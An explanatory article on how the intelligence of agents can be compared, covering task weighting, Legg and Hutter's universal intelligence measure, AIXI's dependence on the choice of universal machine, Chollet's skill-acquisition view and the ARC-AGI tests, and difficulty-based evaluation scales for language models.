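# Comparing Intelligence Across Agents Without a Fixed Standard of Superiority

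## What it means to call one agent more intelligent than another

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person, an animal, a program or a firm. Comparing the intelligence of two agents is simple when they attempt the same task and there is an agreed way to score it. It is harder when nobody has fixed the tasks, the goals or how much each should count, because one agent may do better at some things and worse at others. Calling one of them more intelligent then requires a rule for combining the results, and researchers disagree about where that rule should come from, or whether one exists.

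### Agents, environments and scores

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condenses what they share into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An environment is the task or situation in which the agent acts. At each step, the environment gives the agent observations and a reward, a number that reflects how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. The rewards add up to the agent's score in that environment. An agent's policy is its full rule for choosing the next action based on what it has observed so far.

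One example is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses whether the toss will show zero, one or two heads, and a correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads a quarter of the time each. The policy "always guess one" therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, against 25 cents for "always guess two". Under a more elaborate policy, the player keeps count of past tosses and switches guesses if the coins look biased. Counting gains nothing if the coins are fair, but it can earn a good deal more if they are heavily biased. So even in this simple game, which policy is better depends on which coins the player gets.

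Scoring agents in a single environment also requires deciding how long they will run, or how much a late reward counts relative to an early one. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that collects a reward of 0.9 in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then collects 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, the steady agent has 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900.

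A single environment is too little evidence for comparing two agents' intelligence. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proved that for any agent and any deterministic environment, some other agent earns exactly the same total reward while ignoring everything it observes. It simply replays the original agent's actions in order. A comparison of intelligence therefore has to cover many environments and combine the results in some way.

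### Two agents, two tasks

Suppose agent A scores 90 on one task and 40 on another, while agent B scores 60 on both. The usual way to combine such results is a weighted average, in which the weights express how much each task matters. With equal weights, A leads 65 to 60. If the first task has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*, A's combined score is 90*w* + 40(1 − *w*), or 40 + 50*w*, and B's is always 60. A therefore leads only when *w* is above 0.4.

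| Weight of the first task | A's combined score | B's combined score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 75 | 60 | A |
| 0.5 | 65 | 60 | A |
| 0.4 | 60 | 60 | Tie |
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | B |

Neither agent's performance on either task differs from one row to the next. The verdict came from the weights.

Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how the examiner marks and counts the tasks. If the examiner marks the first task out of 50 instead of 100, A has 45 and 40, B has 30 and 60, and B wins by 90 points to 85. If the examiner keeps the original marks but enters the second task twice, under two names, A's average drops to 56.7 and B's stays at 60. Legg and Hutter make the same point about human intelligence tests, whose results depend on which problems the designers include and how they weight them. Those choices reflect the designers' culture, values and theory of intelligence.

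Something close to the double entry happened on a real leaderboard. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined a public ranking of 4,576 language models that averaged six tests. Two of the tests ordered the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the average counted much the same ability twice. Removing one of the two dropped the leading model to fourth place. Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six tests. The top model changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 models reached first place at least once. Even with weights kept close to equal, the top model changed in 12% of draws. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics test.

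Weights do not always matter this much. *FinTrace* (2026) tests how well 13 language models use software tools on financial tasks, and averages nine measurements to rank them. It checks the ranking by dropping each measurement in turn, changing the balance between the two families of measurements, and replacing the average with the median. The top three models stayed the same throughout, and at most one of the 78 pairs of models changed order. The two findings are compatible, because these changes are milder than random weights and 13 models leave more room between neighbours than 4,576 do. In both cases, no set of positive weights can reverse a lead that holds on every task. Weights can change the order of two agents only when each is ahead on some tasks, and how often that happens depends on the agents and tasks.

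### Measures, comparators and kinds of ranking

The weighted average is one example of a measure, a rule that gives each agent a number on one scale. A comparator determines which of two agents is superior, or whether they are equal, without giving either a number. Comparing the numbers from any measure gives a comparator, but a comparator does not have to come from one. Alexander built a comparator by treating environments as voters in an election between the two agents. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper that uses the same method, gives a practical reason to prefer it. The measure that Legg and Hutter proposed is hard to prove anything with because it involves infinite sums and a quantity that no program can compute.

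These rules produce different kinds of rankings. Some are total orders, in which any two agents can be compared, as any two numbers can, and others are partial orders, which can leave some pairs unranked. If we add an agent C to the example, with scores of 50 and 30, and adopt the cautious rule that one agent is superior only if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one, then A and B are both superior to C but unranked relative to each other. This is different from a tie, which would be a finding that A and B are equal.

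Comparisons can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. No numerical measure can reproduce a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C, even though C beats A. Alexander notes that many practical methods of comparing agents fail to rank them consistently in this way, although his own does not.

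### Three questions

Disputes about superior intelligence often run together three questions that can have different answers.

The two scores alone rank A against C before anyone chooses weights, but they do not rank A against B. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) gives an example from biology. Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This method suits featureless ground but would do very badly in a forest, where navigating by landmarks works better. To rank the ant against an animal that navigates by landmarks, someone has to decide how much desert and how much forest should count, unless some principle can settle the proportions.

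Whether a ranking predicts who wins is a separate question from whether it relies on debatable weights. Ranking chess players by height requires no weights but predicts very little about their games, while a ranking built on debatable weights may predict quite well. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can predict the effects of changes in a company, ranked 12 models on the benchmark and then compared their forecasts of real changes. The benchmark ranking identified the better forecaster in 89% of pairs. One model fell from second place to fifth, but the scores for real changes around it were so close that small differences changed the order. The rank correlation was 0.92, with an interval of 0.50 to 0.92, so the true agreement could be much weaker.

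Such forecasts call for caution. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that nobody can list every environment and task, so a gap will remain between the environments in a test and those an agent meets later. For example, a history teacher who is impressive on historical questions may do poorly on physics, and a test made up of history questions would not show this.

Whether anyone could have foreseen that a prediction would fail depends on whose information one has in mind and when they had it. Legg and Hutter describe a player who faces twenty $10 notes on a table. For each note the questioner asks "Yes or no?", and the player wins the note only by answering "yes". By the thirteenth note any sensible player has worked out the pattern and answers "yes", not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who gives that answer on that round. A less intelligent player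 who never noticed the pattern might answer "no" and live. Someone who had bet on the more intelligent player would lose and could not have foreseen this from the first twelve rounds, although the questioner knew all along. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence consists in choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, even if they sometimes fail.

### What a ranking can miss

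When the higher-ranked agent loses, people usually look for an unmeasured factor, which is anything that affects the outcome but is missing from the measure used to predict it. Two kinds of knowledge often come up as candidates. Tacit knowledge shows in skilled action, but its holder cannot fully state it. Michael Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the example of a cyclist who keeps his balance and cannot explain how. Dispersed information consists of facts that many agents hold in pieces and none holds as a whole. Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) describes the knowledge behind a working economy in this way.

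A factor that a measure leaves out may still be measurable. It is merely unmeasured if someone could have recorded it and nobody did. If a contest between A and B depends on stamina, and the two tasks were too short to test it, the next examiner can add a longer task. A factor is unmeasurable, for the purpose of prediction, when the forecaster has no way to find its value before the outcome. Hayek's example in *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974) is a ball game between players of about equal skill, where the result depends on the state of each player's attention, perceptions, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment of play. An observer may know that these things matter and still have no way to find them out in time. The economist Frank Knight had made a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), where he used "risk" for measurable uncertainty and kept "uncertainty" for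 the unmeasurable kind.

Tacit knowledge cannot be classed simply as unmeasured or unmeasurable. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill, though he thought such studies always incomplete. Knowledge that an agent cannot put into words may also still affect its score, as when a stopwatch records how fast a cyclist completes a course without anyone having to explain how he stays upright. Showing that a factor is unmeasurable requires a further argument about what the forecaster could have observed, and when. The distinction matters in practice because a test that misses a measurable factor can be improved, but an unmeasurable factor limits what any test can do.

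### The main positions

Oldenburg and colleagues place researchers on a spectrum from intelligence realism, which treats intelligence as a single capacity on which all systems can be compared, to intelligence pluralism, which rejects any universal standard. Qualified claims such as "more intelligent at this task" fall in between. Some theorists defend one universal scale for every possible agent, while others accept a scale only for a declared range of tasks. Alexander counts each task as a vote on which agent is more intelligent. More cautious theorists rank two agents only when every task orders them the same way, and others compare agents by their records against each other. Writers who draw on Polanyi and Hayek argue that outcomes often depend on tacit or dispersed knowledge that no scale measures.

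## One scale for every possible agent

An examiner can't pick favourable tasks if the test includes every task. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure covers every environment that a computer could simulate and uses a mathematical rule to weight each one. Unlike Alexander's comparator, it gives each agent a number.

### The case for a universal measure

An IQ score places a person relative to other people. Legg and Hutter think a relative score would be of little use for machines, which may differ from one another by orders of magnitude and whose average changes with each new technology. Tests built for one kind of agent also mislead when given to another. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through other senses. Mental arithmetic once seemed a hallmark of human intelligence, but it is trivial for a computer. A fair comparison of a person, a rat and a program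 needs a scale that is not based on the abilities of any one of them.

Rewards make such a scale possible. An examiner cannot explain a goal to a rat, or to a program that does not understand language, but can reward either for doing the right thing. The measure counts only the rewards an agent collects and ignores how the agent works inside. Critics object that an enormous table of stored answers could then score well without real intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that a system that can succeed in a huge range of environments has the ability they care about, however it works inside. If understanding or creativity improves performance in some well-defined situation, the score already includes the improvement.

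Legg and Hutter made the range of environments as wide as they could by including every environment that a computer could simulate, even those involving chance. They know of no law of physics that falls outside this class. They also wanted a definition with nothing for the examiner to adjust, including how much to discount late rewards. They therefore require that the total reward in any environment never exceeds 1, so that any preference for early rewards is part of the environment.

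### Kolmogorov complexity and the formula

The weight of each environment depends on how briefly a computer program can describe it. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can imitate any other computer. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine print the string. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero in a loop, while a long random string has high complexity because a program that prints it must contain nearly the whole string. An environment's complexity, K(μ), is the complexity of a code number that identifies it.

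If V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, the universal intelligence of π is:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit description gives about one in a million.

Legg and Hutter check the formula against some simple agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner that records which actions earned rewards after each observation scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. It still fails in an environment that rewards an action only when it differs from the previous one. An agent that also remembers its last two steps can handle that case, and one that plans two steps ahead scores higher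 still because it can give up a small reward now for a larger one on the next step. This order matches most people's intuitions, although Legg and Hutter concede that for more complex agents it is usually hard to work out which scores higher.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the scale. It starts with the formula's weights and treats each one as the probability that it is in that environment. It updates these probabilities as observations arrive, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No agent can score higher, because AIXI maximises the quantity that the formula measures. But no computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every string.

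### Why simple environments count for more

The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and any equal positive weight would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Intelligence tests already rely on it. A test-taker who is given 2, 4, 6, 8 and asked for the next number is expected to answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter want agents that apply the razor to benefit on average, so simple environments must have more weight. The weight depends on how simple an environment is, which can differ from how easy it is. For example, an intricate environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

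Equal weights would also fail over a finite list of problems, because of the no free lunch theorem. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a version of it by counting. Suppose an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. A learner has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and must predict what 0 gives. About 288 quintillion rules fit these observations, and they split evenly among the 19 possible answers. If all these rules count equally, every guess, including the natural guess of 0, is right one time in 19. A scale built on equal weights would therefore give a learner who notices the pattern the same average score as one who guesses at random.

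Legg and Hutter mention the theorem only to answer a critic who thought it made universal intelligence impossible. They reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, while theirs are unequal. That answers the critic, but the theorem supports only using some unequal weighting, and many besides simplicity would do. Past experience cannot settle the choice either. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same counting to a series of problems and find that, if every possible series counts equally, knowing everything about the earlier problems gives no information about the next one.

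Simplicity therefore needs its own defence, and in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) doubt that it has one. They find the word vague and know of no serious foundation for the belief that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. They note that the universe contains elementary particles and galaxies, organic molecules and mammals. Their objection is strongest against Occam's razor as a claim about the world. An examiner could still adopt simplicity as a convention, but another examiner could adopt a different one and might get a different ranking.

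### A ranking that reverses with the machine

Even examiners who agree to favour simplicity can disagree about which environments are simple, because the length of a program depends on the language or machine it is written for. Suppose that agent A earns the full reward of 1 in one environment and nothing in another, agent B does the reverse, and the two do equally well everywhere else. The shortest descriptions of these two environments are 3 and 5 bits long on one universal machine, but 5 and 3 bits long on another.

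| Machine | Weight of A's environment | Weight of B's environment | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/8 | 1/32 | A |
| Second | 1/32 | 1/8 | B |

On the first machine, A gains four times as much as B from the two environments, and on the second the ratio is reversed.

This reversal is consistent with the best-known defence of Kolmogorov complexity, the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so switching machines changes a string's complexity by at most a constant, however long the string. The 2025 paper *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* states the theorem and then fixes one reference machine for its analysis. In the example the constant is only 2 bits, but K is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 2 bits multiplies or divides a weight by 4. The ratio between two agents' scores can therefore shift by a factor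 of up to 16, and here it shifts by that full amount, from 4 to 1 in A's favour to 4 to 1 in B's.

Realistic constants are much larger. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, review six decades of attempts to choose a standard machine. Andrei Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose one non-arbitrarily, though he expected reasonable candidates to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Leonid Levin pointed out that where complexity appears in an exponent, only a constant of tens of bits is acceptable in practice. A difference of 100 bits could change the ratio of two scores by a factor of up to 2^200, or about 10^60. The theorem would then guarantee that the higher-scoring agent stays ahead only if its score were more than 2^200 times the other's.

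Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can alter the ranking. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple, and reported that natural choices of machine did not much affect the order of their simple example agents. They did not prove that this holds in general.

### How badly a universal prior can go wrong

Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter looked for universal machines that would make AIXI behave badly. A prior is the set of weights an agent gives to environments before it has observed anything, and it is universal if every computable environment has some positive weight. Each universal machine supplies such a prior. All of these priors satisfy the formal requirements, but Leike and Hutter showed that some are useless.

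Leike and Hutter's first construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent that will live for a known number of steps, m, and has two possible actions. They alter an ordinary machine so that the first m bits of every program act as switches. Wherever a switch is on, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before the environment receives it. Every pattern of switches has equal weight, so on average the environment responds as if the agent had tossed a coin at each step. The agent's actions therefore don't affect its expected reward, so all agents tie on a measure built from this machine, and AIXI has no reason to prefer any action. Leike and Hutter admit that the machine is unnatural, since it has no program of m bits or fewer and they had to tailor it to the agent's lifetime.

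The dogmatic prior works without a fixed lifetime. It can be built around any policy that a computer can follow, however foolish. The prior gives a very large weight to a threatening environment, which looks ordinary as long as the agent keeps to that policy but gives no reward for the rest of time if the agent ever deviates. Suppose AIXI starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favor of being in the threatening environment. Keeping to the policy never changes these odds, because the threatening environment and the ordinary ones produce the same observations until the agent deviates. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the expected reward from deviating is at most 1/101, or just under 0.01. AIXI will therefore keep to the policy as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so.

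A dogmatic AIXI can lose a lot of reward even in an easy task. In one of Leike and Hutter's cases, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the policy it follows gets only every third digit right. It averages 1/3 per digit, while random guessing would average 1/2. Because it never tries another way of predicting, it never learns that the threatened punishment would not have happened.

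Leike and Hutter apply these results to the measure of intelligence. If the measure stays fixed but AIXI's prior comes from a badly chosen universal machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. If AIXI stays fixed, an examiner can choose a measure that gives it a low score, by putting nearly all the weight on an environment that gives no reward forever after AIXI's first action and full reward forever after any other. AIXI then scores almost 0, while an agent that starts with a different action scores almost 1. It also follows that any computable policy, including "do nothing", scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of universal machine.

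Dropping the weights does not fix the scale. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, so Hutter's 2002 proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal does not set it apart. Suppose a challenger seems better than some policy overall. The two must choose different actions after some identical history. We can build an environment that reproduces this history, then gives the full reward forever if the agent takes the original policy's action and no reward otherwise. The original policy earns more there, so the challenger does not do at least as well in every environment. This environment is easy to compute because it stores only one finite history and one action.

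Among all computable environments, then, no agent does better than another on every task, so the cautious rule that ranked A and B above C in the two-task example would not rank any agent above another. Every ordering that the universal measure produces comes from its weights, which depend on the machine.

These results show what can happen with machines that Leike and Hutter designed to cause problems. They do not show that two machines a programmer would consider natural ever rank two agents of practical interest differently. But they do refute the claim that AIXI is best, or that an agent is intelligent, regardless of the machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

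### Why prediction escapes the problem

This mathematics came from the task of prediction, where it provides a guarantee that holds whichever machine is chosen. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, predicts the next symbol in a sequence by combining the predictions of all possible programs, giving shorter programs more weight. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) sets out the argument for the guarantee. If a rival predictor has a program of *n* bits on the chosen machine, the combination includes that program with a weight of at least 2^(−*n*). The combination therefore gives any sequence at least 2^(−*n*) times the probability that the rival gives it. This means that Solomonoff induction's total error, measured as log loss, exceeds the rival's by at most *n* bits, however long the sequence is.

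Changing the machine changes *n*. If the rival's program is 100 bits long on one machine and 300 on another, the maximum shortfall rises from 100 bits to 300. Over a million symbols, that averages 0.0001 or 0.0003 bits per symbol, and both averages shrink towards zero as the sequence continues. The guarantee is weaker for short sequences, where a badly chosen machine can impair prediction throughout. Young notes that a poor enough choice makes the bound on error arbitrarily large, though always finite.

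The measure of intelligence is a single weighted sum. Changing the machine changes the weights by multiplicative factors, and there is no comparable long run in which later observations correct them.

A predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it predicted correctly, so it keeps receiving evidence against a bad prior, but an agent such as AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. Under a dogmatic prior, AIXI learns to predict accurately the rewards its own policy will bring, but it never observes what the alternatives would have brought. Leike and Hutter attribute this to a lack of exploration, since an agent that discounts the future must start collecting rewards before it has learned much. They add that AIXI does succeed at predicting sequences if it cares only about the next reward, because a threat of future punishment then has no effect on it.

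### The search for a natural machine

The simplest reply would be to agree on one machine, and several mathematicians have looked for a suitable one. According to Bauwens and colleagues, Levin proposed a specific construction and Gregory Chaitin defined another using a version of LISP, but apparently nobody else made essential use of either. John Tromp later designed a compact system in which a universal program takes only 425 bits. Compactness makes the constants smaller, but it does not justify giving environments with short descriptions in Tromp's system more weight in a test of intelligence.

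In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by comparing how easily they imitate one another. Leike and Hutter describe his approach as a process that moves from one machine to another, with a probability that depends on how short a program the first needs to imitate the second. The machines visited most often could have been considered the natural ones if the process had settled into a stable pattern, but Müller found that no stable pattern exists.

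Another suggestion is to accept only machines that can imitate a trusted reference machine with a short program, and that the reference machine can also imitate with a short program. Leike and Hutter object that someone must still choose the reference machine. Their figures also suggest that this rule could accept some of the worst machines. With a dogmatic prior that holds an agent to its policy unless expected reward falls below 0.001, the bad machine needs only 10 extra bits to imitate the good one. The length of the program the good machine needs to imitate the bad one depends mainly on how complex the policy is, and a policy of doing nothing is simple.

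Averaging over all universal machines to avoid choosing one does not work either. Young analyses such an average for prediction and proves that it yields exactly the same class of priors as single machines do. The average needs a weight for each machine, and the choice of weights is arbitrary too.

### Added exploration and practical tests

If AIXI gets trapped because it explores too little, one remedy is to add periods of deliberate exploration, as Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) does to an agent like AIXI. In every computable environment, BayesExp's average shortfall from the best achievable reward goes to zero over time, whichever machine supplied its prior. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard. An agent can meet it by falling into a trap, because once escape is impossible, even a tiny reward may be the best achievable. BayesExp must also take exploratory actions that it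 expects to be dangerous or to drastically reduce its reward. Because exploration changes only the agent, an examiner who wants to compare BayesExp with another agent still needs weights, which still come from a machine.

A practical test has to use a particular machine. Legg and Hutter suggest generating random programs that describe environments, running the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length. Because K is not computable, they propose a substitute that also counts a program's running time. Legg and Joel Veness published an approximation of the intelligence measure in 2013. Leike and Hutter cite it for the idea of choosing a "symmetric" prior, under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly one half. This fixes one point on the scale but does not determine how much one environment should count against another, and the examiner's programming language still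 affects which environments have short descriptions.

The older C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s, reduces the problem by restricting which questions are used. People or programs continue sequences such as "a, d, g, j", and a question is included only if one answer has a much simpler explanation than any other. Legg and Hutter note that this makes the test less sensitive to the choice of machine, since a modest change in program lengths will not alter which explanation is simplest. However, the C-Test leaves out every environment in which the agent's actions affect what happens next.

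Other researchers keep the general form of the measure and give up its universality. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on the energy efficiency of intelligent systems, calls Legg and Hutter's measure "practically uncomputable" and replaces it with a finite list of tasks, each with a difficulty weight. A later measure by François Chollet uses a different formula, but *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) argues that the supposedly harmless constant makes this measure highly dependent on the programming language too.

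### Answers since 2024

Ebtekar and colleagues give the most developed recent answer, which does not rely on a neutral machine. They propose that a predictor should favour programs that are short given all the information it already has, which they call its information vantage point. Someone who has memorised *Hamlet* can specify the whole play with the words "Text of Hamlet", while someone without access to the play would need a description thousands of times longer. On this view, the right machine is one with access to everything the predictor has. They prove that a rival can then do better only to the extent that its program already contains information about the data, for example if someone had copied next year's sports results into it.

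This is a better reason for choosing a machine than compactness or convention, and it avoids Dominitz and Manski's objection because it does not require the world to be simple. But the choice then depends on who is predicting. Two examiners with different libraries have different vantage points, so each of the two machines in the example above could be right for one of them. The theorem also concerns prediction, where feedback arrives whatever the predictor says, so it does not solve the problem of the dogmatic prior for an agent that must act. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, is sceptical even about prediction, arguing that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any computable method, one can compute a sequence that defeats it by always choosing a next digit to which the method gives a probability of at most one half.

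Legg and Hutter themselves now use the measure more modestly. Both co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level. The report still describes the preference for simplicity as mathematically well-founded, and cites a guarantee that AIXI will eventually overtake any more specialised method as the range of tasks widens, provided that both have the same training data. But instead of applying the score literally, the report uses it to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, on which a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything is far above a typical person. That comparison hardly depends on how the tasks are weighted, because the stronger system leads on nearly every task that anyone would think to include.

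Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice for closer comparisons. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the measure to tasks of current or future human interest, either by excluding the rest or by giving them less weight. Excluding tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees and, they accept, require strong additional assumptions. A less drastic option is to choose a different universal machine, which changes the weights without excluding any tasks. They also propose gathering as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it. Each approach requires someone to decide which tasks or sources are interesting.

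## Scales tied to a declared range of tasks

An examiner who limits a test to interesting tasks gives up the claim to rank every possible agent. Many researchers consider that a small loss, as long as the examiner states which tasks the scale covers. Readers can then object to the choice of tasks, or accept it and check whether the ranking predicts performance on them.

### Efficiency in acquiring skill

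François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests, defended this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that any measure of intelligence is tied to a scope of application, and that researchers aiming at general AI should use human intelligence as their benchmark. He regarded skill at a task as only the product of intelligence, and defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the tasks.

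Suppose two programs with the same starting knowledge learn a new board game, and both reach an 80% win rate against the same opponents. The first needed 50 practice games and the second needed 50,000. They would score equally on a test of skill, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition, which adjusts for practice and built-in knowledge. He makes this adjustment because a system that generalises badly can still become highly skilled at any number of tasks through unlimited practice or built-in knowledge.

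The comparison becomes harder if the second program needed only 25 games but began with a strategy manual. The examiner then has to decide how many practice games the manual is worth, which adds another debatable weight. Chollet proposes comparing systems that start with similar knowledge. Designers can arrange this for purpose-built puzzles, but few agents outside a test start with similar knowledge.

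*On a measure of intelligence* accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the ordinary notion reduces to it. Skill and efficiency also predict different things. The two programs that reached 80% will be evenly matched if they play each other next week, however they got there, but the faster learner will have the advantage if the organisers change the rules the day before.

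### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI tests, which put Chollet's idea into practice. The first two versions are visual puzzles in which the solver infers a pattern from examples. The third, released in March 2026, has 135 turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. To keep prior knowledge roughly equal, the designers used only basic notions that they expect any player to have. People with no preparation solved every game.

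According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, examiners score each level by dividing the number of actions a human needed by the number the AI needed and squaring the result. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1%. No level can score above 100%, and later levels count for more.

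Under this formula, very different performances can produce the same middling score. If all levels counted equally, an agent would score 25% either by finishing every level in twice as many actions as the human or by matching the human on a quarter of the levels and failing the rest. The examiners also count only actions that change the state of the game, so computing for an hour before each move does not lower an agent's score.

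All the leading models scored below 1% when the test came out. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by early December 2026, but only with a particular harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses in use. With the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

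| Model | Results from (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | none reported |

The choice of harness can change how models rank as well as their scores. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings that preserved its reasoning and summarised older material, and reported 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out software written for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided the company reports them and the cost.

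In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the intelligence behind the first score belonged to the people who wrote the harness, which is a good reason to exclude purpose-built software. But removing every aid also changes the agent, since a model that loses its reasoning after each move is a worse player than the one customers use. To fix a scale, the examiner therefore has to declare both the tasks and what counts as the agent.

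Experience is even harder to control. Keeping test items secret stops a system from practising on them, but not on thousands of similar ones. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 and relied heavily on synthetic training data, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The 2026 winner scored 91.25%. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who built Witness, thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

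Such practice should lower a system's intelligence score under Chollet's definition, because the system has used more experience to reach the same skill, but the ARC-AGI-3 formula has no term for training. The formula also gives the same score to two agents that have both reached the cap, even if one needs half as many actions. The Foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

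### Rating tasks by what they demand

A scale based on task difficulty, rather than the share of tasks an agent solves, need not have a ceiling. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues constructed 18 such scales for language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), and published a revised account in *Nature* in 2026. José Hernández-Orallo, who devised the C-Test, is a co-author.

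Each of the 18 scales has a written guide for rating one kind of demand that a question makes. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 can answer a level-3 question and one in 10,000 can answer a level-5 question. The language model GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with those that human raters reached after discussion (0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good).

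Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions. To measure a model's ability in natural science, for example, they took the questions at each level of natural science demand and kept only those whose other demands were no higher. They then fitted a curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which it would answer half the questions correctly.

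For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, that level was 4.3 in natural science, and it answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. If an examiner repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, the percentage would drop below 40%. The ability would still be 4.3, because repeating questions doesn't change the success rate at each level.

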